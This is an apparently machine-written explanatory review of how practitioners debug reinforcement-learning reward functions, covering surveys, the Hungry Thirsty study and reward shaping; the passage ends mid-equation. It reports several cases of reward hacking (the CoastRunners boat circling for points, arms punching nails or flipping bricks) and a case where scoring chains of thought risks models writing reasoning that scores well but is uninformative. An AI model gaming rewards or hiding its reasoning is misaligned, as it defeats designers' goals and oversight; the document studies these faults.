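# How Practitioners Debug Reward Functions: Evidence from Post-mortems and Reports

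## What does it mean to debug a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a rule called the reward function gives the attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and more recently to improve language models after their first training on text. Debugging a reward function means finding out why a system trained on it behaves in a way its designers did not want, then applying patches (changes to the reward or the training around it) until the behaviour stops.

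Debugging a reward function is only partly like debugging ordinary software. Most software bugs make a program crash or return a wrong answer. A faulty reward function can run for days without an error message and produce a system that is very good at the wrong task, and the designer usually discovers the problem by watching what the system does.

### The training loop

OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, divides the setting into an agent, the system in training, and an environment, such as a game or a simulated room. At each step, the agent observes the environment and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the reward function returns a number that may depend on the action and the situations before and after it. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions; for a language model, this is how it chooses words. One complete attempt at the task is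 an episode, or rollout.

Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, rather than any single reward. Because the policy and the environment can both be random, the precise target is the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes that the policy might produce. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at t steps from the start by γ to the power t, where γ is between 0 and 1. The return then becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. They discount partly because a reward now seems worth more than the same reward later, and partly because the undiscounted sum may grow without limit in a task that never ends.

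Suppose a robot can follow either of two policies in a three-step episode. The first finishes a job and collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10. The second never finishes but collects smaller rewards of 3, 3 and 3 along the way. Without discounting, the finishing policy has the higher return, 10 against 9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, it earns 10 × 0.64 = 6.4, while the other earns 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 = 7.32. Training now favours the policy that never finishes, although the reward function hasn't changed. A longer episode can have the same effect without discounting, because a fourth step brings the total of the small rewards to 12.

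A designer who inspects rewards one at a time can misjudge how much small rewards add up to over an episode. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) traces many cases of reward hacking (gaining a high reward in a way the designer did not intend and would not accept) to this mistake.

### The reward and the task metric

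The reward that training increases often differs from the result the designer cares about. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing and revising rewards, illustrates the difference with a robot arm that must lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function adds up three scores, called reward terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. The task metric is the share of attempts that end in a successful two-second hold. An arm that lifts the cube but drops it every time earns plenty of reward for reaching and lifting, but scores zero on the task metric.

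Training directly on the metric can fail because an untrained arm may never hold the cube for two seconds, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add terms for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping, and accept that the reward then differs from the metric. The paper defines the designer's problem as a search for the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))], where A(R) is the policy produced by training on R, F is the task metric, and E is the average over the randomness of training. The designer changes R but judges the result by F, after a full training run. A reward is therefore faulty if the policy it produces does badly on F, not simply because it differs from F.

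The metric can be wrong too. Two of the paper's researchers watched recordings of policies that had scored well. In one, a simulated care robot scratching a patient's itch earned a high score on the benchmark's own reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Where rewards come from

The oldest source of reward is a hand-written formula. One example is the formula for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in a widely used benchmark. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, documents it as healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost. The robot earns a fixed amount (1 by default) for every step in a healthy state, plus a reward for moving forward. It loses reward for strenuous actions (control cost) and hard contact (contact cost).

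When a goal is hard to write as a formula, designers can train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two outputs people prefer. They usually fit the network, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, so that the probability of preferring the first output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first output's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The designer no longer writes the reward but has to pay for the comparisons, which are expensive in large numbers.

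The third source is a program that checks the outcome, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing an answer with the known solution. These rewards are called verifiable rewards, and they are typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Much of the recent training of language models on mathematics and programming uses them.

### Three faults that look alike

A designer sees bad behaviour or a training curve that does not rise. At least three different faults can cause these symptoms, and they need different fixes.

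The first is a coding error, where the program does not compute the reward its designer intended. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes a fix for one such error. Earlier versions gave the healthy reward on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy, so the term did not separate good states from bad ones. In another case, with some versions of a software library, the simulator reported all contact forces as zero, which silently removed Ant's contact penalty. Users in the GitHub report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* pointed out that the rewards for Ant and Humanoid, a simulated human figure, now differed between versions. One asked whether this was intentional, which the robots' behaviour could not have shown.

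Such errors also occur in the largest training runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The error exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) to the reward function. Anthropic had meant to exclude this text from scoring, because a model whose reasoning is scored may learn to write reasoning that scores well rather than reasoning that is informative. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

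The second fault is a correct program that rewards the wrong thing. Its standard example is a boat race.

### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, December 2016) describes the case of CoastRunners, a video game in which the aim, as most people understand it, is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, used it as the reward, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

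The trained agent did not finish the race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove against the direction of the race. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Every part of the software worked as written. The designers mistakenly assumed that a score made for human players, who want to finish anyway, would suit an agent with no inclination to finish. DeepMind (2020) later classed the targets as a shaping reward that had changed which policy was best. That describes the effect fairly, but in OpenAI's account the points came with the game, and OpenAI had not added them to speed up learning.

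Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies besides more careful design. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, and would then try to complete the course because nearly all people do. People could also rate its episodes, and Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward in which finishing matters. They warn that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving it matters little even where the stakes are higher. The post is good evidence of the fault, but they don't report retraining the boat, so it gives no evidence on whether the remedies work.

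Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, recalled being annoyed by the post because its point seemed obvious, but conceded that no other video of a misspecified reward was as compelling. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, went much further and saw no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that merely correlates with being helpful. Clark made this claim in a speech, and whether it holds depends on what has happened with rewards for language models.

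### When a sound reward teaches nothing

The third fault is in the learning. Irpan describes HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated robot whose reward is its forward speed, which is a reasonable reward for running. In one training run, the robot ended up travelling on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned to fall forward, which earned more than standing still, then learned to flip over with one burst of force, which earned slightly more, and that by then wriggling forward upside down was easier to learn than getting up. In 2018, Irpan thought that reward hacking was the exception and getting stuck like this was "much more common", a judgement based on one researcher's experience with games and simulated robots.

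Language models get stuck more completely under GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers fail, each scores zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a programming problem that all scored zero, though some were partly right. It reports that 83% of attempts on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, received no reward.

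The paper concludes that such training needs a denser signal than pass or fail. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a case where denser rewards did not help. On a graph-search task that the starting model never solved, the researchers tried recent methods that included denser rewards, incentives for varied answers and better assignment of credit to individual steps. The model learned the task only when they added easier examples to the training set, with no change to the algorithm. A model that sometimes succeeds may well benefit from a denser reward, but one that never succeeds seems to need easier problems first, rather than further changes to the reward.

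Comparing returns helps distinguish the three faults. The designer takes an episode of the wanted behaviour, from a human player or a scripted controller, and scores it with the reward function. If the score disagrees with a hand calculation, the code is wrong. If the code is right but the wanted behaviour scores lower than what the system already does, as human play did in CoastRunners, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If the wanted behaviour scores higher but the system still does not find it, the fault is in the learning.

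*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a version of this test. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. To check whether the learning was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple scripts, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the problem was in the reward function.

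Fixing one fault in a reward function can introduce another. Irpan notes that a designer could give the boat 1 point only if it finishes within a set time. That removes the incentive to circle, but an untrained boat may never finish in time, in which case the reward is sound but provides no learning signal.

### The debugging loop

In practice, designers propose a reward, train a policy on it, observe what the policy does, then revise the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that the field jokingly calls this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the process slow, ad hoc, and dependent on expertise that specialists in other fields often lack.

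Irpan retells a case that shows two rounds of debugging. A researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The robot punched the nail in with its limbs. The researcher added a reward term for picking up the hammer and retrained the robot, which then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard the story secondhand, in a talk.

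Each iteration requires a training run, which changes how people debug. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) records a spare-time attempt to rebuild a system that learned from human preferences. Training kept failing, and Rahtz took a couple of months to find the cause, an error in how the code rescaled rewards and image data. The reward model's accuracy had looked fine throughout. Because runs took up to ten hours, trying the first idea that came to mind wasted whole weeks, and Rahtz made better progress by thinking through every plausible cause before starting the next run.

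Random variation between runs makes it harder to tell whether a reward works. Rahtz reran a previously successful configuration three times, and it succeeded once. If the true success rate is one in three, a single run of a good patch will fail two-thirds of the time, and three runs will all fail about 30% of the time. A designer can easily discard a sound reward after a few failed runs, or keep a bad one after a lucky run.

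### Where practitioners report their faults

Most of this work is barely documented in publications. Irpan observes that negative results are the ones researchers run into most often and find hardest to write up. Research papers tend to report the finished reward. Irpan could only guess from the number of terms and coefficients in a long formula, taken from a paper on stacking Lego bricks, that its design had taken "a lot" of time. Appendices can include more of the history, such as the exact weights or the variants that did not help.

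Companies sometimes publish post-mortems of a single failure, as OpenAI did with the boat, and they also release long technical reports with new models. A system card from Anthropic, for instance, has sections on monitoring behaviour during training and on tests for reward hacking. The company chooses what to disclose in both kinds of document. Issue trackers, where users report faults in shared software, are less selective but rarely record how a fault affected anyone's results.

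Hobbyists' logs are the most detailed accounts, but they cover the least important systems. Rahtz's log records that the project took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in computing. It also describes the wrong turns, including a correction to the reward model's code that broke training altogether, even though the model's measured accuracy stayed the same.

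## How do practitioners design rewards, according to surveys and controlled studies?

A log like Rahtz's shows how one person debugged one system. To find out what designers usually do, researchers have surveyed them, written to people who had published papers, and watched designers work on a small task with a known right answer. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is the most extensive of these studies. It combined a survey of 24 practitioners, training experiments on thousands of reward functions, and an observed study of 30 people designing rewards.

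### Trial and error is the usual method

The 24 survey respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies or at two US research universities, and all had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their most recent one by trial and error. Respondents could give several answers about where the first version came from. Fifteen had reused a reward someone else had written, 15 had relied on intuition about how the agent would learn, and only 10 had specified a performance objective.

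Most participants judged a reward by the behaviour it produced. Eighteen watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric over time, but only two scored example episodes with the reward function. Scoring examples needs no training run, so a designer can rule out some bad rewards in a few minutes instead of spending days retraining an agent on them. It also helps show whether a bad result comes from the reward or from the learning.

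Thirteen survey respondents had changed the reward because the agent's performance levelled off too low, and 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its settings for the same reason. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole the agent was exploiting. This fits Irpan's impression that agents get stuck more often than they hack the reward, although a plateau in performance is also easier to notice than a subtle loophole.

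Research on self-driving cars shows the same habit. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, and wrote to the researchers behind ten of them for details. Researchers behind eight papers described how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or swapped the terms until the trained policy satisfied them.

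Knox and colleagues object to trial and error when designers use it to rewrite the problem statement so that one particular algorithm does better. They accept it for tuning shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and for cases where designers learn something about what they want by watching the agent.

### A gridworld with a known answer

Booth and colleagues tested whether trial and error produces good rewards using Hungry Thirsty, a toy task from 2009 in which the right behaviour is easy to compute. A survey cannot test this, because nobody can check the respondents' rewards against the right behaviour. In the task, an agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some routes. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and a meal keeps hunger away for a single step. At each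 step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and walks back to the water.

The designer sets a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write the four rewards in a fixed order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty. The task metric written this way is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Every algorithm available in the study could learn from that reward, so participants had no need to shape it.

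The 30 participants came from four US universities and each had an hour. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. They chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings in a notebook, which plotted the task metric, the return under their own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The first 12 used a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

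Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, and 97% of them added shaping even though the plain metric would have worked as the reward. Half noticed a specific error at least once before changing their reward. Others guessed. One participant, P28, assigned "some arbitrary small value" to being fed but thirsty.

The small grid let Booth and colleagues calculate the best policy for each participant's final reward directly, so bad luck in training could not make a sound reward look faulty. They then compared how well that policy kept the agent fed with how well the best policy for the plain metric did. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards matched the plain metric, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The remaining 53%, or 16 of the 30 participants, had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task.

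That standard is strict, since a reward counts as a failure if it goes wrong in any layout, and only five of the 30 failed in the easy one. But participants were supposed to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were. The notebook made this harder to check by moving the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent. Someone who trained only a few agents might never see the layout that broke their reward, and one reward could look better than another just because its agent had a shorter walk.

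### Why P25's agent stays at the water

Participant P25 assigned the maximum reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both, reasoning that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking looks sensible given that a thirsty agent cannot eat.

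An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 on every step. An agent that does the task cycles through walking to the food, eating, walking back and drinking. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, so it eats for about ten steps on average before it has to return. The table gives the approximate reward for one cycle on the four-by-four grid, where the food can be three to nine steps from the water.

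| Part of the cycle | Reward per step | Food nine steps away | Food three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Eat until thirsty | 1.0 | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 10 × 1.0 = 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 9 × −1.0 = −9 | 3 × −1.0 = −3 |
| Drink | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 4.0 over 29 steps | 8.2 over 17 steps |
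| Average per step | | about 0.14 | about 0.48 |

When the food is nine steps away, the agent collects a total reward of about 60 over a 200-step episode by staying at the water, compared with about 28 by following the cycle P25 wanted. When the food is three steps away, the cycle seems to earn well more than staying at the water.

These figures are rough because they ignore discounting, assume that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food, and count the last step of eating at the full 1.0 even though the agent is thirsty by then. Correcting for thirst lowers both averages and brings the three-step figure down to just over 0.3, so even the easy layout is nearly a tie. The plain metric [0, 0, 1, 1] avoids this problem at any distance, because an agent that stays at the water earns nothing.

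P25's approach was typical. Booth and colleagues coded the participants' statements and found that 83% set rewards by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up, or that the agent might spend much more time in some states than in others. Booth and colleagues conclude that designers treat the reward as a rating of the current state, while training increases the sum of rewards, and that this mismatch was the main cause of the invalid rewards. A 2015 study by Knox and Stone had already found the same focus on the present in non-experts who trained agents through feedback.

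The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on interpreting transcripts, and ranking states did not always lead to a bad reward. About 25 participants ranked states and 16 submitted invalid rewards, so at least nine of the rankers submitted a valid one. Understanding the problem did not guarantee a good reward either. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state and fails when food and water are far apart.

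A designer who knows the principle still has to do the calculation for the layouts where the reward is most likely to fail. Software can help find those layouts. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) studied 14 robotics experts who revised rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds, and compared ways of choosing the next environment to show them.

Designers can also choose rewards whose sum has a plain meaning, as Knox recommends in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, its return is minus the number of steps it took. If it earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, its expected return is the probability of winning. The return under [0, 0, 1, 1] is the number of steps on which the agent was fed, whereas the return under P25's reward doesn't measure anything a person would want to count.

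### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even a reward that encodes the task can fail when the training method changes. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative under the algorithm and settings the designer tested, but loses to it across the wider range that people might use. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data but badly on new data.

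Designers who tune a reward by trial and error keep whichever version works best with the algorithm at hand, so the reward is likely to suit that algorithm better than others. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons between algorithms will then tend to favour the one used during tuning. They add that designers probably train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, so the reward is untested in the later stage of training.

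To measure the effect, Booth and colleagues drew each of the four Hungry Thirsty numbers from nine values between −1 and 1. They removed reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action, and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again.

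They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, 0.04 when it changed from 0.99 to 0.5, and 0.12 when it changed from 0.8 to 0.5. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another under the first setting, it has about a 54% chance of doing so under the second, close to the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

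The researchers also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. These take longer to train, so this test used 107 rewards that the study's participants had written, all valid in the easy layout. Five of the six pairs had a tau between −0.08 and 0.13. PPO and A2C, which are closely related, had a tau of 0.25.

In one case, Q-learning agents trained with the reward [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1] stayed fed for about 6 of 200 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 47 when it was 0.8. These are averages over 1,000 further runs at each setting, so chance cannot explain the gap.

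The rankings probably disagree less than the correlations suggest. Each score in the rankings is an average of only ten runs, and random variation between runs pushes any correlation towards zero. For example, in the paper's first ten runs with the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], DDQN agents stayed fed for an average of about 46 steps per episode and A2C agents for almost none. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, a much smaller difference but still a large one. Ranking the same rewards twice under identical settings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

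Despite the low correlations, one reward did well in most of the settings tested. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In the 1,000-run tests, it did about as well at 0.5 as the reward that had ranked first there, and at 0.8 it did better than the previous winner. It was clearly beaten only when the researchers raised the learning rate. This reward depends on hunger alone, so it is the task metric rescaled and shifted by a constant. Knox notes in the lecture that rescaling a reward, or adding a constant when all episodes have the same length, does not change which policy is best. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the unmodified metric. In this task, the shaping that nearly every participant added was often worse than leaving the metric alone.

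Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, and found it in 15 (68%). P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], under which DDQN agents hardly ate.

The 68% figure comes from a loose test of overfitting. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and rejected beat their final choice under any one of three algorithms, by a margin equal to four extra fed steps per episode. With about three rejected rewards and three algorithms, each participant had roughly nine chances to qualify. The test also ignored the algorithm and settings the participant had actually chosen, so it cannot distinguish a reward that fitted them too closely from one that was a poor pick. A more informative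 figure, which is still high, comes from the researchers' average over the three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had rejected a clearly better reward.

Participants had little reason to avoid overfitting, since their bonus depended on how well their reward worked with their own algorithm. An engineer who needs only one working robot has little reason to either. Overfitting causes harm when other people reuse a reward, as 15 of the 24 survey respondents had done, or when a team changes its algorithm and keeps the old reward. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a learning aid that designers can retune for each algorithm.

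### How far the findings reach

Booth and colleagues list first among their study's limits that it used only one toy task, Hungry Thirsty. The 30 "experts" were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. They were also given a task metric, which designers of real systems often lack. That suggests real tasks are harder, but real designers have more than an hour and can ask colleagues. The 53% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often working systems have faulty rewards, though it does show that people trained in the field can choose four reward values badly even for a grid of 16 squares.

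A later experiment tested more experienced people on a harder task. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 practitioners who had master's degrees or doctorates and used reinforcement learning in their work. Participants set the weights of eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of recorded landings, with an expert's preferred landing marked in each pair, and saw the new return for every landing each time they changed a weight. Six of them also saw an alignment score, which measures how well the reward's ranking of the landings matches the expert's preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) had first tried out this score in Hungry Thirsty, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*.

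Agents trained on rewards from the five participants without the score landed on the pad in 20% of attempts on average, compared with 63% for the other group. The standard error for the unaided group was also 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards almost never did. These participants could see the sums that P25 had overlooked, so forgetting that rewards accumulate cannot fully explain the poor results. Eight weights on very different scales are hard to balance by hand, even with the returns on the screen. However, the groups are tiny, and the difference barely reached statistical significance.

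Other work suggests exact weights sometimes matter less. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated people who point at and track targets with an arm. When the reward did not penalise effort, varying the weight on distance to the target by a factor of about a thousand made hardly any difference. But too large a penalty on effort made the simulated person fail the task. Smaller bonuses worked better in the tracking task, and the researchers suspect this is because the arm could collect the bonus many times in one trial. These results are compatible with the gridworld study, because a reward can still work after changes to most of its weights but fail when one term adds up to more than the designer expected.

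Intuitions about how to revise a reward may not transfer any better than the rewards themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for automated systems that write and revise rewards, and found that only four clearly helped across tasks and methods.

For language models, the closest equivalent is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain conducted for the research group Epoch AI. They spoke to 18 people at large AI laboratories, newer ones, and start-ups that build training tasks for them. These designers mostly write graders (programs or models that score an attempt) instead of choosing weights, but they follow much the same loop. One start-up founder said that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Interviewees consistently named resistance to hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become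 less prone to hacking over the previous year.

To avoid the opposite fault, a sound reward that teaches nothing, several interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, before they would train on it. A task typically cost between $200 and $2,000, and one company in the field put the computing cost of training at about $2,400 per task, so a bad grader can waste more money on computing than the task itself cost. These are opinions, some from people who sell the product, and Barber and Denain did not measure how often graders fail.

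The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Knox and Stone co-wrote both the driving review and the gridworld study, and Stone also co-wrote the Lunar Lander experiment. Most participants were researchers or students in the field. Reward design skills are probably scarcer outside research. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023), a report on bringing trained agents into big-budget game production, notes that most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions.

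### What published papers leave out

Knox and colleagues examined ten driving papers in detail and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode, and time step length. For the other nine, they had to get the missing details from the authors. Without those details, a reader cannot tell which policy a reward formula favours.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for training models to write, repair and test code, still calls for researchers to report explicitly how they designed their rewards.

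Publishing only the finished reward also hides faults. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and suggest that trial and error had caught them before publication. If so, a published reward without obvious faults may have had several serious ones in earlier versions, and the lack of reported faults in a field is weak evidence that its designers rarely encounter them.

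This limits what we can learn from public accounts, including those in the following sections. They can show that a fault happens and how it works, and some report tests of a repair. They cannot show how common a fault is, because designers are more likely to write up a dramatic fault, such as a boat spinning in circles, than a minor one, such as a weight that was slightly too small. They probably also make repairs look more reliable than they are. The unaided participants in the Lunar Lander study adjusted their weights about 50 times each, and a typical paper would have reported only the final set.

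## Why do rewards for partial progress go wrong, and when is there a safe repair?

Nearly every participant in the Hungry Thirsty study added shaping, although the task did not need it. Many real tasks require shaping because an untrained system succeeds too rarely to learn from success alone. A few researchers and hobbyists have described the shaping rewards they abandoned as well as the ones they kept. In the best-known failures, the system learned to go on collecting the reward for progress without ever finishing the task.

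### When success is too rare

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. When the arm earned 1 for every step on which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, it made no progress. The same kind of reward was enough when the task was only to lift a brick, or only to stack one already in the gripper, because random movements sometimes achieved those.

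A single, delayed signal can be enough for an agent to learn from. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle using only a penalty for falling over. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. An untrained rider falls on every attempt, so every attempt provides information about which actions postpone the fall. It would hardly ever reach a distant goal, so a reward for arriving would provide almost no information.

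Randløv also points out that with sparse rewards, the designer only has to say which situations are good and which are bad, and doesn't need to know how to solve the task. Shaping gives up part of this advantage, because the designer also has to say what progress looks like and can get it wrong.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, went on to the harder problem of balancing and riding to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, according to a description quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent received a reward for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point.

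If the reward was proportional to the distance gained and the goal was far away, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earned the agent about 40 metres' worth of reward as it moved towards the goal, and it lost nothing as it moved away. It could repeat this for as long as it stayed upright. The natural fix is to penalise moving away at the same rate as moving closer is rewarded, so that a full circle earns no net reward.

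In *Shaping*, a university lecture, Parr (2024) retells the story and attributes the failure to a reward for balancing that adds up until it outweighs the reward for arriving. That could happen, but Randløv and Alstrøm describe a different fault. Parr's other example is closer to theirs. A robot footballer earns a reward for touching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

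### Three failures with Lego bricks

Popov and colleagues divided the stacking task into stages and gave each stage a higher reward than the one before.

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125, or a smooth value from 0 to 0.125 that rises as they approach |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick held and moving towards the second | a smooth value from 0.25 to 0.5 |
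| Bricks stacked | 1 |

They then tested how much of this the arm needed. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it grasp much sooner, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when the smooth terms guided it between stages. The best policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

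The researchers mention three failures they had while developing this reward. In one, the terms for reaching and grasping taught the arm to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, the arm would not put the brick down, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. In the third, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Retellings usually add that this point was on the brick's underside, which rises when the brick tips over.

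The fix for the flipping was presumably to correct the reference point. The final grasping term gives a reward only when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which Popov and colleagues say is possible only if the arm is holding it.

The arm that would not let go is harder to diagnose, because the final weights clearly favour stacking. Under those weights, an arm that holds the brick in the best position for the last 100 steps earns at most 50. An arm that lets go, earns nothing for five steps and then has the bricks stacked for the remaining 95 steps earns 95. Either the earlier weights were different, or the reward was sound and the arm was stuck because it was still bad at stacking and lost up to 0.5 per step whenever it tried to let go and failed.

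Popov and colleagues also found a fix that needed no reward shaping. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an already trained controller, so the arm was often close to finishing. With a reward only for success, a new controller learned the task within 1 million steps in every training run, compared with nearly 10 million steps using the shaped reward and ordinary starts. This method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task. A cruder version, which sometimes started the arm with the brick already in its gripper, did not work without shaping.

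### Paying for changes in position

A general repair for the circling bicycle appeared a year after the original paper. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their answer starts with a potential, written Φ, which is a number for each situation that says how promising it is. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the designer adds

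γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor used in training. A move to a more promising situation generally earns a bonus, and a move back costs about as much.

The bonuses cancel when the agent adds them up over an episode. With discounting, three steps from s₀ to s₃ earn

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

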